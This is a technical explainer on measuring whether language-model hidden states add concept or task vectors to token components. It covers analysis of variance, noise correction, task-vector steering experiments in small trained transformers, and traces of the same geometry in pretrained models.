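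The proof extends to tables with many tokens. If a stands for a property of the token, such as whether it is capitalised, the proof requires only one token that has the property and one that lacks it.

If a linear probe classifies every hidden state correctly, it also classifies the cell means correctly, because the average of scores on one side of the threshold is on that side too. So no linear probe can classify exclusive-or perfectly when the cell means are additive. A probe could still be right 99% of the time in principle, if a few extreme hidden states in each cell move its average to the wrong side of the threshold. High accuracy is strong evidence of an interaction only when the context remainder isn't this lopsided.

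A failed exclusive-or probe, however, is weak evidence for additivity. The original four-cell example has an interaction term, but no linear probe can separate the two exclusive-or pairs, because the line from A with x to B with y crosses the line from A with y to B with x at (1.75, 1). In the three-dimensional example, the third coordinate is 1 for one pair and −1 for the other, so a linear probe can recover exclusive-or perfectly. Exclusive-or is linearly readable only if there is an interaction and it points far enough away from the concept and token components.

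A model with an additive middle layer can still use exclusive-or, because the nonlinear function in a later feedforward layer can compute it from the sum.

### Linear in each setting, but not across settings

A concept can also shift all the hidden states in one group of tokens by one vector and all those in another group by a different vector. Suppose that changing the concept moves tokens x and y by (2, 0), and moves tokens z and w by (0, 2). A researcher who tests only x and y, or only z and w, finds perfect additivity. The average shift across all four tokens is (1, 1), which is wrong for each of them.

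Sonthalia and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 46 image encoders mentioned earlier. They call each kind of picture, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers, a regime. A concept is locally linear if it has a consistent direction within each regime and globally linear if the direction is the same across regimes. Fragmented linearity is their term for local linearity without global linearity.

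To estimate a direction for the change from 2 to 3, they took 100 pictures of each number in each regime. They paired the pictures to minimize the total distance between partners, aiming for pairs that differed in little besides the number. Within a regime, they used cosine similarity to compare each pair's difference with the average of all the other differences. Across regimes, they compared the differences in one regime with the average direction from another. They then tested whether each result was higher than for random pairs of pictures, correcting for the number of tests.

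The table gives the percentage of these tests that were significant for six of the ten changes they studied, and for all ten together:

| Change | Within a regime | Across regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| 2 to 3 | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

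Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that directions carry over when the visual cue stays the same. For example, a horse has much the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, whereas three fingers don't look like the digit 3.

A comparison can be statistically significant even when the cosine similarity is close to zero. In one model trained on labelled images, the cosine similarity for the change from 2 to 3 was 0.45 to 0.59 within regimes. Across regimes, 4 of the 12 comparisons were significant, but their cosine similarities were only 0.03 to 0.05. In a CLIP model, all 12 cross-regime comparisons were significant, with cosine similarities of 0.08 to 0.29. A "globally linear" concept can therefore have very unequal shifts.

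The values within regimes are harder to interpret. Each difference between two pictures includes everything else that differs between them, which lowers the cosine similarity even if the underlying shifts are equal. The similarity would be 0.5 if the shift were perfectly shared and the unrelated part of each difference were about 1.7 times as long as the shift. This unrelated variation can't explain the drop from about 0.5 to 0.05 between regimes, because it is the same in both comparisons. In the model trained on labelled images, the number and the kind of picture must therefore interact.

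Fragmentation varied between models, and those with more consistent directions within regimes also tended to have more consistent directions across them, for all ten changes. Where directions carried over, a direction from one regime could also classify pictures from another. The study used only images, so its percentages are not estimates for language models. Sonthalia and colleagues note that language makes a shared concept explicit in a way that pictures don't, as in "3 fingers" and "the digit 3".

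## How the interaction term is measured

Comparing the directions of concept shifts can reveal an interaction but not its size, which researchers measure with two-way analysis of variance. The usual version handles single numbers, such as a field's yield under each combination of seed and fertiliser. The version for hidden states differs only in using squared lengths of vectors instead of squared numbers.

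### The procedure

1. Choose K concepts and V tokens, such that every token can occur with every concept.
2. Run the model on several texts for each combination, and record the hidden state at the token's position in one layer.
3. Average the hidden states in each cell.
4. Compute μ, θ_k and ν_a from the cell means, and subtract them from each cell mean to get γ_ka.
5. Average the squared lengths of θ_k, ν_a and γ_ka over all the cells, and divide the interaction's average by the total of the three.

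The first step is harder than it looks, because the tokens must be identical across concepts. For this reason, Houghton and colleagues count "walk" and "walking" as separate words. If they pooled the two, the noun cell might contain mostly "walking" and the verb cell mostly "walk", and the cells would differ even in the embedding matrix, before context has any effect. When the tokens are identical, the interaction should be close to zero at the embedding layer, which researchers can use as a check. Houghton and colleagues measured less than 1% there.

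Few words occur often enough as both a noun and a verb. Houghton and colleagues found only 78 that appeared at least ten times as each in 706,323 words of English text. Comparing the same words across tasks is even harder, because many words make no sense in many tasks ("Paris" has no antonym). Yan and colleagues note that a direct test in a pretrained model would require reliable interaction estimates for a large set of real tokens, and they ran their analysis of variance only on small transformers they had trained themselves.

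The last step works because the squared lengths add up. Writing m_ka for the cell means,

(1/KV) Σ_ka ‖m_ka − μ‖² = (1/K) Σ_k ‖θ_k‖² + (1/V) Σ_a ‖ν_a‖² + (1/KV) Σ_ka ‖γ_ka‖²

Expanding the square on the left also produces cross terms such as θ_k · ν_a. These cancel when summed over the whole table because the components sum to zero, even if the concept and token components are far from orthogonal.

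In the four-cell example, the concept components are ±(1, 0), the token components are ±(0, 2) and the interaction terms are ±(0.5, 0.5). The average squared lengths are therefore 1, 4 and 0.5, which add up to 5.5. The interaction share is 0.5/5.5, or 9%.

### A share of what?

The interaction share can be small even when the concept shifts point in different directions. In this example the share is 9%, but the concept shifts, (3, 1) for token x and (1, −1) for token y, are 63 degrees apart. The share is small because the token component makes up 4 of the total of 5.5, and that component doesn't affect whether the concept shifts are equal. Excluding the token component leaves 1.5, of which the interaction is a third.

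When there are two concepts, this second fraction is the share of the shifts' average squared length that a steering vector can't reproduce if it is the same for every token. The average squared length of the two shifts is (10 + 2)/2 = 6. The average shift is (2, 0), which has a squared length of 4. The remaining 2, a third of the total, is specific to the token.

A larger token component hides the problem by shrinking the interaction share without changing either concept shift. If the token components were ±(0, 20), the share would fall to 0.1%. Large token components are likely in language models, because a token's embedding enters the residual stream at the start and persists unless later layers cancel it. In Houghton and colleagues' models, the token component was the largest of the three in every case.

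Some researchers also report the interaction as a share of the variation between individual hidden states, which includes the context remainder. The choice of denominator can greatly change the share. In the last layer of the largest Pythia model that Houghton and colleagues studied, the interaction between words and the noun–verb distinction is about 7% of the variation between individual hidden states, about a quarter of the variation between cell means, and about three quarters of the variation between cell means that depends on grammatical class. The 7% figure is relevant to how much of a hidden state the interaction accounts for, and the three-quarters figure is relevant to whether "verb" has a single direction.

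Nor is 100% the right figure to expect from a model with no additive structure. If each cell mean were an unrelated random vector, the averages for each concept and token would still differ a little by chance, and the expected interaction share would be roughly

(K − 1)(V − 1) / (KV − 1)

This is 33% for a two-by-two table and 59% for three tasks and six tokens, the size of Yan and colleagues' tables. For the fraction that leaves out the token component, the corresponding figure is (V − 1)/V, or 50% for two tokens. The example's 9% should therefore be compared with 33%, and its 33% with 50%.

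### Averaging noise looks like interaction

A measured cell mean is an average over a limited number of texts, so it differs from the true one by chance. Let σ² be the average squared length of the context remainder ε, and n the number of cases per cell. The chance error in each cell mean then has an average squared length of σ²/n. Part of this error ends up in each component, and the interaction's part is

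(K − 1)(V − 1)/(KV) × σ²/n

The fraction is the number of free vectors in the interaction term divided by the number of cells. In the four-cell example with σ² = 20 and n = 10, the fraction is ¼, which adds ¼ × 20/10 = 0.5 to the measured interaction and makes it 1 instead of 0.5. The concept and token sizes also grow by 0.5 each, and the interaction share rises from 9% to 14%. If the true interaction were zero, the measured share would still be about 8%.

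Noise makes a model look less additive than it is, especially in larger tables, where the interaction has far more free vectors than the concept component. With 4 classes and 60 words, 177/240 of the error goes into the interaction and only 3/240 into the class component.

More data reduces the error, and researchers can easily get more when they generate the text themselves. Yan and colleagues used 1,024 sequences per task. Natural text provides fewer examples, and the words in Houghton and colleagues' study typically occurred 15 to 19 times in each class.

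Their remedy is to split the cases in every cell into two halves and run the whole decomposition on each half. They then take the dot product of the two estimates of each component instead of squaring one estimate. If the halves' errors in an interaction term are e₁ and e₂, this gives

(γ + e₁) · (γ + e₂) = ‖γ‖² + γ · e₁ + γ · e₂ + e₁ · e₂

The errors come from different cases, so they are independent, and the last three terms average to zero. When a researcher squares a single estimate, the last term is ‖e‖², which is never negative and so does not average to zero. This method's result can be slightly negative by chance, but the method also needs at least two cases per cell, and Song and Zhong's data have only one.

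To judge whether a component is really there, Houghton and colleagues redraw the split 200 times and check whether the resulting 95% interval excludes zero. They tested the method on 252,000 simulated datasets. No model was involved. They chose the components themselves, added random variation between contexts, and checked whether the analysis recovered what they had put in. The datasets had 27 to 180 words, two or four classes, 8 to 2,048 dimensions, and 10, 24 or 100 cases per cell. These are the results for 24 cases per cell and at least 768 dimensions:

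| True interaction share | Median measured share | Middle 95% of runs | Runs that detected an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 0.0–0.9% | 5% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 9.1–10.9% | 100% |
| 20% | 20.3% | 19.3–29.8% | 100% |
| 50% | 50.3% | 49.4–58.7% | 100% |

The false-positive rate was about 5%, as expected for a 95% interval. For the interaction, the rate varied between 3% and 10% depending on the number of dimensions. Making the variation between contexts fifty times as large as the variation between cells did not inflate the median.

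Individual measurements are less reliable than the medians. A true share of 20% was sometimes measured as nearly 30%. With 10 cases per cell, across the full range of settings, 5% of the datasets with no interaction gave a share above 6%. With 100 cases per cell, that 6% threshold fell to under 1%.

The simulation also made the errors in the two halves independent, which they may not be in natural text. If several uses of "walk" come from the same article about hiking and are split between the halves, their errors are correlated and don't fully cancel.

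### Uneven counts and oversized dimensions

Real words are rarely used equally often as nouns and verbs. Houghton and colleagues give each cell mean the same weight, regardless of how many cases the cell contains. If they weighted the cells by frequency, the cross terms in the decomposition would no longer cancel, so the three sizes would not add up to the total.

Equal weights let a noisy cell with few cases count as much as the others. In the noise formula, 1/n becomes the average of 1/n over the cells. If the forty cases in the four-cell example fell 18, 18, 2 and 2 instead of ten to each cell, the noise would add about 1.4 to the interaction instead of 0.5. This is a good reason to set a minimum count per cell, such as Houghton and colleagues' ten. An empty cell has no mean, so researchers must drop a token or a concept, or estimate the components by regression from the cells they have.

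Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a few dimensions of a transformer's hidden state have far larger means and variances than the rest. Analysis of variance sums squares over all dimensions, so these few can dominate the total. In a hidden state with 768 dimensions, a single dimension with a thousand times the variance of each of the others would supply more than half of the total variance.

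Houghton and colleagues therefore first divide each dimension by its standard deviation. Like any change of coordinates, this can alter the interaction's share. For nouns and verbs in the last layer, the share changed by less than half a percentage point in all six models. The class component changed more. In the largest Pythia model, rescaling reduced it from 12.4% to 8.6% of the variation between cell means, which raised the interaction's share of the variation that depends on class from about 66% to 74%.

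Rescaling weights every dimension equally, whether or not later layers use it. To check whether this affected the result, Houghton and colleagues repeated the measurement on the model's logits. The interaction share changed by at most 4.5 percentage points.

### Contexts that differ between classes

Some differences between contexts are systematic. For example, "play" often occurs as a noun in texts about theatre and as a verb in texts about children or sport. Splitting the data doesn't remove this difference, because it appears in both halves. Since nouns and verbs in general don't share it, it becomes part of the interaction term rather than the class component.

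The measured interaction would be misleading if the model merely copied traces of the surrounding text into the hidden state in the same way for every word. To estimate how much of the interaction arises this way, Houghton and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts each hidden state from the one at the previous position. They trained the map on other words, so it could learn how context carries over in general but nothing about the words under study. They then applied it to the hidden states just before those words, ran the decomposition on the predictions, and compared the predicted interaction with the real one.

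In the last layer, the predictions accounted for 8–21% of the interaction, depending on the model and the grammatical category. In earlier layers of some models, they accounted for up to 44%. Deliberately matching each word with another word's predictions reduced the figure to zero. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network changed the results by at most 3 percentage points.

This makes simple copying an unlikely explanation for most of the interaction. However, the map receives only the hidden state one position back, while attention can copy information from much earlier. The test also can't separate grammar from meaning. If the model uses the context to interpret "play" as a drama, the result counts as genuine interaction because it depends on the word, even though it may have little to do with the concept "noun".

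A cleaner solution is to draw the contexts independently of the word and its class. Houghton and colleagues do this in their artificial language, where any context can accompany any combination of word and class. This is impossible in English, because the context determines whether "play" is a noun.

### Continuous inputs

In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, the current input is a list of six real numbers, x, instead of a token from a fixed set. The hidden task is a set of weights for combining the six numbers. No input occurs twice, so there are no cells to average.

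They use analysis of covariance instead, which compares two regressions:

h = μ + θ_k + Bx + ε

h = μ + θ_k + B_k x + ε

The first regression uses the same matrix B for every task, so changing the task shifts the hidden state by the same vector for every input. The second regression uses a separate matrix for each task. R² is the fraction of variation that a regression explains. The interaction share is the increase in R² from the first regression to the second, divided by the R² of the second.

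In a simple example, the hidden state is a single number, the input x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and two tasks are equally common. The hidden state is 1 + 3x in one task and −1 + x in the other, so the best shared slope is 2. The mean squares are 1 for the task component, 4 for the shared slope, and 1 for the difference in slopes, so the interaction share is 1/6, or about 17%.

Both regressions assume that the hidden state changes linearly with x. If it instead followed a curve that differed between tasks, the method would count that part of the interaction as unexplained variation. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the second regression left only 4–8% of the variation unexplained in the layers they report, so any interaction missed this way was at most a small part of the variation.

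### Predicting a cell left out of the fit

If additivity holds, the components estimated from some cells should also predict the mean of another cell. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) test this in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They leave out one combination of attributes, fit one vector per attribute to the remaining combinations by least squares, and add the vectors for the missing combination's attributes to predict its embedding. They repeat this for every combination.

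In a complete table of concepts and tokens, this test contains no new information. The prediction misses the cell mean by exactly

KV / ((K − 1)(V − 1)) × γ_ka

In a two-by-two table, the error in predicting one cell from the other three is 4 times that cell's interaction term. This is why predicting "A with x" gave an error of (2, 2) when the interaction term was (0.5, 0.5). With 4 classes and 60 words, the factor is only 1.36.

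The test is more useful for incomplete tables, where simple averages don't work. One of Guo and colleagues' datasets contains 2,458 sentences from dialogues, such as a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema. Each sentence has three or four labels from a list of 47, such as "genre" and "location". Only 90 label combinations occur, but regression can still estimate a vector for each label.

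Guo and colleagues score the predictions by squared error, by cosine similarity with the true vector, and by whether the true vector is the candidate closest to the prediction. The last two measures can be misleading. In the four-cell example, the prediction for A with x is (1.5, 2.5) and the true mean is (3.5, 4.5). Their cosine similarity is 0.99 because both vectors contain the grand mean. Subtracting the grand mean from both vectors lowers it to 0.24.

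Whether the closest candidate is the correct cell depends on how far apart the cells are. The predictions for A with x and A with y are wrong by the same distance, but the first fails because it is closest to B with x, while the second succeeds because it is closest to the correct cell.

Guo and colleagues test for statistical significance by comparing the scores with those they get after shuffling the labels. Better scores with the real labels show that the labels are related to the vectors. This is weak evidence of additivity, because a table with sizeable concept and token components can pass the test despite a large interaction. Comparing the scores between layers is more informative. In one sentence-embedding model, Guo and colleagues found that the scores improved with depth and then declined at the top layer.

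### Exchanging a component inside the model

Steering tests how the model uses its hidden states, which none of the methods so far do. If hidden states are additive, subtracting θ_A from a hidden state with concept A and adding θ_B should give the state the model would have had with concept B, and the output should change accordingly.

If there is an interaction, exchanging A for B produces a state that is wrong by γ_Aa − γ_Ba. In the four-cell example, the exchange turns (3.5, 4.5) into (1.5, 4.5) when the token is x, but the true mean for B with x is (0.5, 3.5). Whether this error matters depends on how the later layers respond to it.

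Yan and colleagues use a variant of this exchange. Their hidden states may contain a blend of several tasks, because it isn't always clear from a short sequence which task produced it. So they remove the part of the hidden state that lies along the task vectors and insert a blend of their own choosing. They compare the model's output with the ideal predictions for that blend using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are the same.

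One experiment used three tasks, each with its own probabilities for which symbol follows which. The exchange reduced the average divergence from 0.23 to 0.06. Random vectors of the same length only reduced it to 0.22, so the improvement depends on the direction in which the hidden state is changed. Yan and colleagues also kept the correct plane but assigned the vectors to the wrong tasks. The divergence was 0.14 when they swapped two vectors and 0.20 when they mislabelled all three, so the individual task vectors matter as well as the plane that contains them.

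This is good evidence that the model uses the task component, but weaker evidence for additivity. The interaction share was 12.5% at the layer where they made the exchange, so the exchange can work well without exact additivity. Later layers may be insensitive to the error that the interaction causes. An average over all the symbols could also hide a few for which the exchange works badly.

A failed exchange is not conclusive either, because the altered hidden state may be unlike any that occurred in training, and later layers may then respond unpredictably. Removing everything along the task directions can also delete part of the token component if the two overlap. In the previous section's example of overlapping components, which is exactly additive, the mean is (2, 1) for A with x and (0, 1) for B with x. Subtracting θ_A and adding θ_B gives (0, 1), the correct mean for B with x. Removing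 the whole first coordinate and inserting θ_B gives (−1, 1), because this also deletes the 1 that x contributed to that coordinate.

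## Transformers trained on sequences with a known hidden task

A researcher who generates the training sequences knows the hidden task behind each one and can calculate the correct prediction at every step. Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on such sequences and measured the interaction share in each layer. The correct predictions limit the values this share can take in the last layer.

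### What correct predictions require

Yan and colleagues don't make the argument that follows, which applies the earlier result about log-odds to their data sets. If the last hidden state is additive and the context remainder is negligible, the log-odds of any next token b over another, c, are the sum of a task part and a token part:

log [ p(b) / p(c) ] = F(k) + G(a)

A model can therefore combine accurate predictions with an additive last layer only if the correct log-odds split in this way.

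The equation applies to the hidden state after any final normalisation. Normalisation may create or remove additivity if it rescales some cells more than others. Yan and colleagues describe their models' logits as a linear function of the last hidden state, in which case the equation applies directly to the states they measured. If a normalisation step comes between the two, the equation applies to those states only approximately.

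In the simplest data set, each task is a biased six-sided die, and a sequence consists of 128 rolls of one die. The next roll doesn't depend on the last one, so the correct log-odds depend only on the die. G(a) is therefore zero, which makes an additive last layer possible.

In another data set, each task is a Markov chain, a table that gives the probabilities of the next symbol after each of six symbols. Some Markov chains meet the condition. Take a simpler example with two symbols, x and y. In the first task, the odds that x rather than y comes next are 4 to 1 after x and 2 to 1 after y. In the second, they are 2 to 1 after x and 1 to 1 after y. Switching from the first task to the second halves the odds after either symbol. But if the second task's odds after y were 4 to 1, the switch would halve the odds after x and double them after y, and no sum of a task term and a symbol term could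 produce that.

Yan and colleagues draw every row of every table independently at random, so the tasks share no structure that would produce additivity. With three tasks and six symbols, additivity would require 50 independent quantities all to be zero by chance. Because the rows are independent, the correct log-probabilities behave like unrelated random vectors, one per cell, and their expected interaction share is 10/17, or 59%.

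The remaining case is regression, in which the answer is w · x plus some noise, for task weights w and an input x. If w̄ is the average of the weights over the tasks, the answer for task k is

w̄ · x + (w_k − w̄) · x

The first part is the same for every task, and the second is pure interaction. With three independently drawn tasks, the interaction makes up, on average, two thirds of the variation in the noiseless answer. But the answer is one number, while the hidden state has 128 dimensions and can also hold the input itself, so the interaction could be a much smaller share of the variation in the hidden state.

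None of this restricts the earlier layers, which can still be additive.

### The models and what they have to infer

The models for dice and Markov chains each have six layers, 128 dimensions and roughly 1.2 million parameters. The regression model has 16 layers of the same width. Each model took less than an hour to train on one graphics card. The main measurements used three tasks per data set, and the model received no label identifying which task had produced a sequence.

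The model therefore has to infer the task from the context, and Bayes' rule gives the best possible inference. For example, suppose two dice are equally common, one fair and one loaded to show a six half the time. After a single six, the probability that the die is loaded is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 0.75. After two sixes in a row, it is 0.9.

Yan and colleagues propose that the hidden state represents such a belief as a blend of task vectors:

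h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν_a

where the weights β are at least zero and add up to one. In the example with two dice, θ_fair = −θ_loaded, so the task part of the hidden state would be 0.5 θ_loaded after one six and 0.8 θ_loaded after two. As the context grows, the weight on the true task approaches one and the formula becomes the additive decomposition.

They break this picture into four properties: stability, additivity, interpolation and Bayesian agreement. Stability means that ε shrinks to zero as the context grows. Interpolation is the blending formula for shorter contexts, and Bayesian agreement means that the blend's weights match the probabilities from Bayes' rule.

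They estimate the weights by projecting each hidden state onto the plane through the three task vectors. The weights agreed closely with Bayes' rule in all three data sets. In layer 3 of the Markov model (counting from 0), the task with the largest weight was also the most probable task at essentially every position they tested, and a regression on the weights explained 98% of the variation in the probabilities.

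Yan and colleagues also treat this agreement as evidence for the other three properties, because the full formula implies them. But the weights depend only on the part of the hidden state that lies in the plane of the task vectors, so a large interaction outside that plane would not change them. The agreement was even closer in the last Markov layer, which is the least additive of all. Close agreement shows that the model tracks the task well, but additivity has to be measured separately.

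### The interaction grows with depth

These are the interaction shares at the end of the sequence for dice and Markov chains:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Markov chains | <0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

And these are the shares for regression, in the layers that Yan and colleagues tabulate:

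| | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.7% | 4.0% | 8.1% | 11.7% |

As predicted, the dice model stays additive throughout, and the other two become less additive toward the output. In the last layer of the Markov model, the interaction share is not far below the 59% expected for the correct answers.

Noise is an unlikely explanation. With 1,024 sequences per task, each cell has about 170 cases on average. The context remainder was at most 7% of the total variation in the dice and Markov models. By the formula in the previous section, noise of that size should add no more than about 0.1 percentage points to the interaction share. The shares have no error bars, though, so it isn't clear how much they would vary between training runs or random draws of the three tasks.

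Yan and colleagues conclude that the interaction is small in most layers and that this confirms the additive model. That is a fair description of the table, but some of the small values are weaker evidence for additivity than others.

Dice are an easy case because the correct prediction doesn't depend on the current token. The model never has to combine the hidden task with the token, so its additivity is weak evidence about models that do.

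The first two Markov layers are also weak evidence for additivity, because they seem to contain little information about the task. In a separate regression, the task label explained only 3–5% of the variation left unexplained by the current token and the model's logits, compared with about 70% in layers 2 and 3. If changing the task barely moves the hidden state, the interaction will be a tiny share of the total whether or not the shift is the same for every token.

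Comparing the interaction with the task component alone would be more informative, but Yan and colleagues don't report the size of that component. They do say that token variation is "comparable to task variance" in layer 3 of the Markov model. If the two were equal, each would make up about 44% of the variation between cell means. The interaction would then account for about 22% of the variation that depends on the task, compared with 83% for unrelated random vectors. So a single task vector would capture most of the effect of changing the task, but far from all of it.

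The table gives a lower bound on the interaction in the last two layers. The task component and the interaction together can't exceed 100% of the variation between cell means, so the interaction must be at least 42% of the task-dependent variation in layer 4 and at least 51% in layer 5. By the last layer, more than half of the task's effect on the hidden state is specific to the current token.

Layer 3 was less additive in a variant with eight symbols and 64 additional, rarer tasks, where the interaction share was 25%. The variant made both changes at once, so it's unclear which one mattered, but the 12.5% figure doesn't hold for middle layers in general.

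### Is it a real interaction or just the prediction?

Yan and colleagues argue that additivity only appears to break down in the late layers for Markov sequences. A linear regression on the task label, the current token and the model's own logits explained 92–97% of the variation in hidden states in every layer. The blending formula, which doesn't use the logits, explained only 60% and 52% in the last two layers. They infer that the variation it misses comes from the model forming its next-token prediction rather than from a genuine interaction between task and token.

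The regression shows that the interaction becomes more closely related to the logits in later layers. The logits' unique contribution, which is the share they explain of the variation left over by the other two predictors, rose from about 5% in the first two layers to 86% in the last. Over the same layers, the task label's unique contribution peaked at 71% and then fell to 42%.

Adding the correct logits to the regression doesn't remove the interaction, because the cell means are just as non-additive as before. In a Markov chain, these logits depend on the combination of task and current symbol, and by the log-odds argument they can't be a sum. Including them represents the interaction as a separate feature, much as "match" did in the four-cell example. The explanation is also partly circular in the last layer, where Yan and colleagues say the logits are computed linearly from the hidden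 state they are supposed to explain.

Under either description, a task vector from a late layer averages very different shifts, and Yan and colleagues recommend taking task vectors from the middle layers.

### From a sum to a lookup

Yan and colleagues give an explicit construction showing how a model can get a non-additive answer out of an additive layer. It uses one unit for every pair of a task and a token.

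Suppose the task vectors and token components are linearly independent, so none is a linear combination of the others. (This requires the version of the vectors that does not sum to zero.) Then each task i has a linear readout that returns its weight β_i, and each token j has one that returns 1 if the current token is j and 0 otherwise. The unit for the pair (i, j) adds the two readouts, subtracts 1, and replaces negative values with zero. It works like the unit for "walk" as a verb in the first section, but also handles blends of tasks.

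Take a belief of 0.75 in task A and 0.25 in task B, with current token x. The unit for A and x gives 0.75 + 1 − 1 = 0.75, and the unit for B and x gives 0.25. The units for token y give 0.75 − 1 and 0.25 − 1, which are both negative, so they output zero. If each unit now writes the correct next-token probabilities for its pair, multiplied by its output, the total is

0.75 × (probabilities for A after x) + 0.25 × (probabilities for B after x)

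This is exactly the Bayesian prediction. One more layer approximates the logarithm of these probabilities, because the softmax will exponentiate whatever it receives.

With three tasks and six tokens, the construction needs 18 units, and each feedforward layer in these models has 512. An additive middle layer therefore contains all the information the model needs, so additivity there does not reduce accuracy. The construction would also make the interaction appear in later layers, as it does in the measurements.

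However, the proof shows only that suitable weights exist. It omits normalisation and uses a specially designed unembedding matrix, and Yan and colleagues don't claim that training finds the same solution. A lookup over pairs also wouldn't scale to a large language model. With a thousand tasks and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it would need 32 million units, while a layer in such a model has thousands. A pretrained model would have to use regularities that many pairs share.

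### Changing the task inside the model

The exchange experiment from the previous section worked on all three data sets. The average KL divergence from the ideal prediction fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

The divergence fell by about three quarters for both dice and Markov chains, even though the interaction share was much larger for Markov chains. An interaction of that size apparently did little harm on average.

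The later layers respond to intermediate points between task vectors, rather than just switching to the task with the largest weight. To test this, Yan and colleagues calculated the ideal prediction for the most heavily weighted task alone. For Markov chains, that prediction's divergence from the target was 0.09, compared with 0.06 for the model after the exchange. The gap was widest for evenly balanced blends, where picking one task discards the most information.

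The exact direction of the task vectors also matters. Rotating the three vectors by 30 degrees within their own plane raised the divergence from 0.06 to 0.075, and a 60-degree rotation raised it to 0.11.

How the vectors were estimated mattered less. Yan and colleagues recovered almost the same vectors without task labels by subtracting the average hidden state for each current token and then sorting the results into three clusters. But when they skipped the subtraction, the estimated vectors included some token variation and the divergence after the exchange rose to 0.09, although the clusters still matched the tasks.

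### Tasks that the model never memorised

The results so far cover three tasks that the model saw thousands of times. A task vector is an average over sequences from one task, so it is a useful summary only if the model has learned to recognise that task. In further experiments, the three main tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks shared the other 10%.

With few minor tasks, the models predicted as if every sequence came from a task in the training set. With many, they behaved more like a statistician who has never seen the task before. For dice, the corresponding ideal prediction for a face is

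(number of times it has come up + 1) / (number of rolls + 6)

For Markov chains, it is the same formula applied to the symbols that have followed the current one.

In the Markov models of standard width, the change occurred at around 150 minor tasks, mainly because the amount of data for each task was shrinking. When Yan and colleagues held the data for each task fixed, models with up to 256 minor tasks still relied on tasks they had memorised.

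A table for six symbols has 30 free numbers, but three task vectors that sum to zero span only a plane, so the model can't represent an arbitrary new table as a blend of the three. Yan and colleagues proved that if the predictions for new tasks vary in many more ways than the plane has dimensions, an accurate model whose output changes smoothly with its hidden state must use hidden states outside the plane. In the models trained on many minor tasks, hidden states for new tasks were nearly orthogonal to the plane.

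They then suppressed each set of directions in turn. In the middle Markov layers, suppressing the task plane removed 132% of the benefit that the model normally gets from context on the main tasks, but only 13% of the benefit on new tasks. The first figure can exceed 100% because they subtracted 2.5 times the task part of the hidden state, which pushes the state past the point of having no task information. Suppressing a different set of directions, which they had chosen to disrupt the minor tasks, removed 2% of the benefit on the main tasks and nearly all of it on new ones.

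This narrows the claim of additivity to a short list of memorised tasks, which these models represent as the sum of a task vector and a token component. On a new task, the same model relies on running statistics, which change as the context grows and have no fixed task vector.

### When the current token is not enough

In a first-order Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the task and the current symbol. If it depends on the last two or three symbols, the hidden state has to retain the earlier ones too, and they end up in the context remainder. In layer 3 of a model for chains with a memory of two symbols, the task and the current symbol left 66% of the variation unexplained, compared with 79% for a memory of three.

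Yan and colleagues improved the decomposition by replacing the current token with a window of recent tokens. The unexplained share fell to 13% and 6%, and the interaction between task and window was at most 1%. This additivity is weaker than it may seem, because the component for a window can contain any amount of interaction between the tokens inside it.

A sample of 1,024 sequences would also give only two cases per cell, because eight symbols and a memory of three make 512 windows per task. Averages over so few cases include much of the context remainder. In models with just two symbols, where this is less of a problem, the interaction share was still about 20% for memories of three and five.

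Their fourth data set can't be repaired this way. Each task is a string of 20 balanced brackets, like "(()())" but longer, and there are 16,796 possible strings. The characters of one string appear in order at random positions in a stream of unrelated tokens. The next bracket may depend on one that appeared much earlier, so no fixed number of recent tokens is enough.

A running count of unmatched opening brackets, one compact summary the model could keep, left 58–84% of the variation in the hidden states unexplained, depending on the layer. The full sequence of brackets so far left only 2–4% unexplained. In the final layer, a small classifier given a two-dimensional projection of the hidden state told apart the 35 possible sequences of seven brackets with 98.6% accuracy.

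The hidden state therefore isn't stable. The model represents two contexts differently when they are at different points in the string, even if they share the same task and current bracket, so ε stays large. Yan and colleagues didn't measure the interaction term γ for this data set, so the result isn't strictly a counterexample to additivity. But even if γ were zero, a sum of task and token would describe these hidden states poorly.

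### Traces of the same geometry in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for task vectors in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. They used 12 single-word tasks, such as translating English into French or giving the antonym. Each prompt contained 20 examples in the form "word: answer", followed by a new word and a colon. They recorded the hidden state at that last colon.

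The weights on the task vectors behaved much as in the small models. With one example in the prompt, the correct task had the largest of the five weights no more often than expected by chance, but with four examples it did at least 97% of the time in every model. After 20 examples, the average weight on the correct task was 0.94 to 0.96.

The task vectors explained the most variation around the middle of each network, between 51% and 70% depending on the model. Gemma-3-4B was an exception to the overall pattern because even ordinary prose with no task had a large projection onto its task vectors.

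A similar experiment used statements by a persona instead of word pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weight on a "psychopathy" persona rose from one third to 0.95 as the number of statements in the prompt increased from 0 to 128. When prompts mixed statements from two personas, the weight changed almost linearly with the proportions of the mixture.

These results show that the task component exists in real language models and grows with the evidence. They can't show that it adds to the token component, because the current token was always a colon. ν_a was therefore the same in every prompt, and the table had only one column. The new word is at an earlier position, and any interaction between that word and the task is part of the variation that the task vectors don't explain.

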